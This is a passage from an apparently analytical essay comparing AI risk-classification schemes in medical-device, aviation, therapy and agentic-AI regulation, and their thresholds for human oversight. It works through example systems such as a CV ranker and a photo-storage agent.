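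IMDRF accounts for people's ability to catch errors, but only by assumption. Under its definition, treatment for a serious condition usually isn't time-critical, which gives users a chance to notice a bad recommendation. If lay people use the software without professional support, a serious condition counts as critical, so an app that diagnoses one moves from category III to IV when patients use it alone. This adjustment is sensible, but IMDRF doesn't require anyone to measure how many errors doctors or patients catch.

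The matrix's boundaries are also hard to apply. Software that predicts colorectal cancer in high-risk people is in category III, while software that predicts stroke or heart disease is in category II. IMDRF places the stroke and heart disease software in the cell for informing doctors about a critical condition. But its explanation describes detecting early signs of a condition that isn't normally time-critical, which sounds more like driving the management of a serious condition. Both cells are category II, but a manufacturer that took the milder reading on both axes, informing doctors about a serious condition, would arrive at category I.

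In the author's adaptation of the matrix to everyday software, hiring is "serious", photo storage is "non-serious", and software that decides belongs in the left-hand column. The pre-screener and the automated recruiter would then be in category III, the CV ranker and the photo agent in category II, and the CV formatter in category I. Tying the CV ranker with the photo agent is better than ranking the photo agent higher, but the two systems were a factor of 35 apart in the harm model.

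IMDRF's *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025) adds detail to the matrix without replacing it. It lists 15 features for manufacturers to consider, including the degree of autonomy. It has a level between supervised and independent software for software that acts alone on only some results. For example, a program might clear normal findings by itself and send abnormal ones to a clinician. This level would suit the pre-screener, which is hard to place on ordinary autonomy scales.

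The 2025 document also states that experts have no agreed way to estimate how often software will fail. It suggests setting the probability of failure to 1 and estimating the likelihood of harm from other factors where possible. In the harm model, that means assuming every output is wrong and estimating how many people would act on it and how badly they would be hurt. This is useful for comparing systems before anyone has tested them, but it does not reward a developer whose software is unusually accurate.

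IMDRF doesn't combine the 15 features into a score, and says it isn't prescribing a single "correct" category for any device. With that many features, two regulators can agree on all the facts about a program and still classify it differently.

### Aviation levels, with evidence matched to risk

EASA (2026), the EU's aviation safety agency, sorts AI by its relationship with the person who uses it:

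- Level 0: the system gathers and analyses information with no link to a decision.
- Level 1: it helps a person gather information, analyse it or decide.
- Level 2: it makes decisions or takes actions automatically while a person oversees it.
- Level 3: it operates with little or no human intervention in real time.

Some levels have subdivisions. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article on aviation training, reports that Level 1A is assistance in general and Level 1B is help with making decisions. EASA guidance published in March 2024 divides Level 2 into cooperation and collaboration. In cooperation (2A), the system helps the user reach the user's own goal, and the designers fix the division of tasks in advance. In collaboration (2B), the system and user share a goal and can reassign tasks as they go. During a descent, for example, a 2B system might control the speed while the pilot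 controls the aircraft's attitude and trim.

The distinction between 2A and 2B helps designers, because a system that can reassign tasks in flight has to communicate much more with the pilot. It is less helpful for judging danger, since a fixed division of tasks can also be bad.

Grading by level alone would also put some systems in the wrong order. An unattended system that monitors birds around an airport would rank above one that tells a pilot how to avoid another aircraft. EASA avoids this by also considering the safety risk and how much people rely on the system when it sets how much effort must go into showing that the system is safe. The advice to the pilot would therefore need stronger evidence than its level alone would require.

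The agency also describes an exemption that is much closer to the catch rate than the usual exemption for decision support. Software tools used by approved aviation organisations may not need qualification, a formal demonstration that the tool is fit for its job, if someone fully and independently verifies their outputs. A tool does need qualification if people rely on its output in safety-related work without such verification. To verify a maintenance schedule drafted by a program, for example, an engineer would have to work out the schedule separately and compare the two, rather than just read the draft and sign it.

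This seems the best of the exemptions considered so far, because it depends on whether anyone checks the output and not merely on who has the final say. But full verification takes up much of the time the tool was supposed to save, so many companies would probably prefer to qualify the tool.

The agency has also ordered its guidance by autonomy. The 2024 document covered Levels 1 and 2, and only models that stop learning before approval. In June 2026, EASA proposed guidance for Level 3, in which the person may be remote or absent, and invited comments until 12 August. A regulator can reasonably start with the systems it understands best, even if some of the systems it covers later turn out to be less dangerous.

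### Sorting by use first

Illinois combines the gradings more simply. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, signed in August 2025, covers only therapy and sorts AI by what it does there. Licensed therapists may use AI for administrative work such as scheduling and billing, and for support such as keeping records. They may not let it make independent therapeutic decisions or conduct therapeutic communication with clients, and it may draft treatment plans only if they review and approve them. Violators can be fined up to $10,000 per violation.

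This law covers neither the photo agent nor the CV ranker, so they can't change places under it. In therapy, mistakes can be very serious, and the reviewer is a trained professional who knows the client. Those are fairly good conditions for a rule based on human review, although the law doesn't require anyone to measure how well therapists catch errors.

Illinois's ban on therapeutic conversation shows that "a person decides" can be ambiguous, since the person could be the client or the therapist. A therapy chatbot with no tools would rank low on most autonomy scales because the client reads its words and chooses what to do, but no therapist approves those words first. Illinois judges autonomy by the therapist's role, which makes sense when the user is the person who needs protection. The law also bars therapists from letting AI detect clients' emotions or mental states, even if the result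 would only be advice.

Illinois still has to decide what counts as therapy. A company can call its chatbot a wellness companion and stop advertising treatment while its users keep talking to it about the same problems. Sorting by use first removes the reversals, but companies can still evade the rules by claiming that their product falls outside the regulated use.

Park (2023), in *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation*, also sorts tasks by their application and their interaction with people, but doesn't put them in order of strictness. Instead, each class gets its own regulatory aims:

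| Class of AI | Main aims |
|---|---|
| Autonomous | Safety |
| Allocative | Fairness and explainability |
| Punitive | Accuracy and explainability |
| Cognitive | Accuracy, robustness and privacy |
| Generative | Preventing infringement and misuse |

Under this scheme, nobody has to decide whether the photo agent is above or below the CV ranker. The photo agent would have to be safe, and the ranker, which seems to be allocative, would have to be fair and explainable. The laboratory chatbot would be subject to duties about misuse, which none of the three gradings in the first table applied to it.

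Park argues that a single package of duties for all high-risk systems can't be justified when some raise safety problems and others raise problems of bias or privacy. That is a good objection to grading every system on one scale, but the classes overlap. The automated recruiter acts alone, allocates jobs and writes its own messages to applicants, so it could belong to three of them. A regulator could apply all three sets of duties, but it would still have to decide how much evidence each duty requires, and for that it needs some measure of how dangerous a system is.

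### Scores and checklists

Another approach is to score a system on many factors. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) uses twelve, including autonomy, reversibility, the sensitivity of the data and the number of people an error could affect. Each factor gets a score from 1 to 3. A single 3 puts the agent in the high-risk tier, as does the highest level on Feng and colleagues' scale of user roles. These rules are meant to keep an average from hiding a serious danger.

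In their illustrative scores, a typical decision-support system totals 17 out of 36 and falls in the high-risk tier, because some of these systems handle regulated medical or financial data. An agent that makes purchases and payments is more autonomous but totals 15 and falls in the medium tier. Advice again ranks above action, which might be reasonable when comparing a medical tool with an agent that buys stationery.

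But the result depends on a doubtful score. The payment agent gets 1 for "action authority", a score the rubric defines as read-only or advisory. The rubric gives a 3 to agents with full authority to carry out transactions, which is what this agent does. Changing that one score to 3 would put the agent in the high-risk tier beside the decision-support system. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that users may interpret the rubric differently.

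The rule that any score of 3 decides the tier also means that adding a factor can raise a system's tier but never lower it. If each of twelve factors independently had a 10% chance of scoring 3, about 72% of systems would be high-risk. In the illustrative scores, four of the seven types of agent are in the top tier and none is in the lowest. Such a scheme avoids overlooking dangers, but a regulator can't use it to decide which of the many high-risk systems to inspect first.

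Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which its Infocomm Media Development Authority published in January 2026, is voluntary and has no tiers. It asks organisations to consider several factors together, including how much error the agent's field can tolerate, what data and outside systems the agent can reach, whether anyone can reverse its actions, and how autonomous it is. It recommends human approval at important points, such as before irreversible actions, and warns that automation bias can weaken that approval.

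An organisation that followed this advice carefully would probably give the photo agent few controls and the CV ranker more. It could also let one agent do some things alone and stop it before it does others. Reversibility is useful for deciding which, but it depends on what the agent is connected to. Commands to an industrial chemical process are not reversible, but Zheng and colleagues count a programming agent's changes to a source-control repository as reversible because the repository keeps the earlier versions.

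Singapore's approach removes the reversals by leaving the ranking to judgement. This suits guidance, since a company can weigh facts that no legislature could list. It would be harder to use as a legal trigger, because two honest companies could weigh the same factors differently, and a dishonest one could always find a factor that made its agent look safe.

### Thresholds that move

Engin and Hand (2025), in *Toward Adaptive Categories*, argue that a system can move between categories. They would track it on three dimensions: who has the authority to decide, how far the process runs without people, and who is accountable for the result. A fraud detector might run without supervision but only flag payments for a person to review. If the bank then let it decline payments by itself, the detector would need stronger safeguards, even though its software hadn't changed.

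They name four points at which oversight should change:

- People can no longer check every output and have to rely on samples.
- Explaining how the system works is no longer enough, so oversight has to test its results.
- The system stops merely giving information and begins to decide.
- Separate systems begin to behave as a group.

Engin and Hand compare this to medicine, where doctors classify people as overweight at a body mass index of 25 and obese at 30. The index is continuous, and experts can move the cut-offs when they learn more. Banks likewise keep scoring borrowers the same way but change the score they require when the economy changes.

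The idea works well for the CV ranker. An ordinary autonomy rule would classify the ranker the same way after recruiters stop opening the lower-ranked files, even though its ranking now determines who gets an interview. Engin and Hand would detect the change by tracking how often people override a system, and they suggest that a hospital audit its clinicians' override rates for this reason. Clinicians might override the software less because they defer to it more or because it has improved, so the hospital would also need planted errors like those described earlier to tell which.

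Body mass index is calculated from height and weight, and two doctors using a ruler and a scale will get nearly the same numbers. Nobody has a comparable instrument for authority or accountability. Engin and Hand acknowledge that measuring a system's position on each dimension is still an unsolved problem. Until someone solves it, a movable threshold adds another point on which a company and its regulator can disagree.

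Movable thresholds can also make the law unpredictable. A company that designs a product to fall under a threshold may find that the threshold has moved by the time the product is ready. Engin and Hand recognise this danger and want thresholds to move only after substantive changes in what AI can do. They would also keep fixed categories, such as the EU's risk tiers, as a baseline and adjust oversight within them.

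That combination would correct the reversal, because the use would set the tier and the three dimensions would affect only the oversight within it. The dimensions couldn't do this alone because none of them measures severity. The photo agent would still score higher than the CV ranker on how far it runs without people.

The point at which people can no longer check every output is much easier to measure than the other three thresholds. If a proper review takes three minutes and an employer has 40 hours of reviewers' time a week, its staff can check 800 decisions. A system that makes 5,000 decisions a week is far past that threshold, whatever the employer's policy is. An inspector could use the payroll and the system's logs to establish that at least 4,200 decisions had no proper review, but not how many errors the reviewers catch in the 800 they check.
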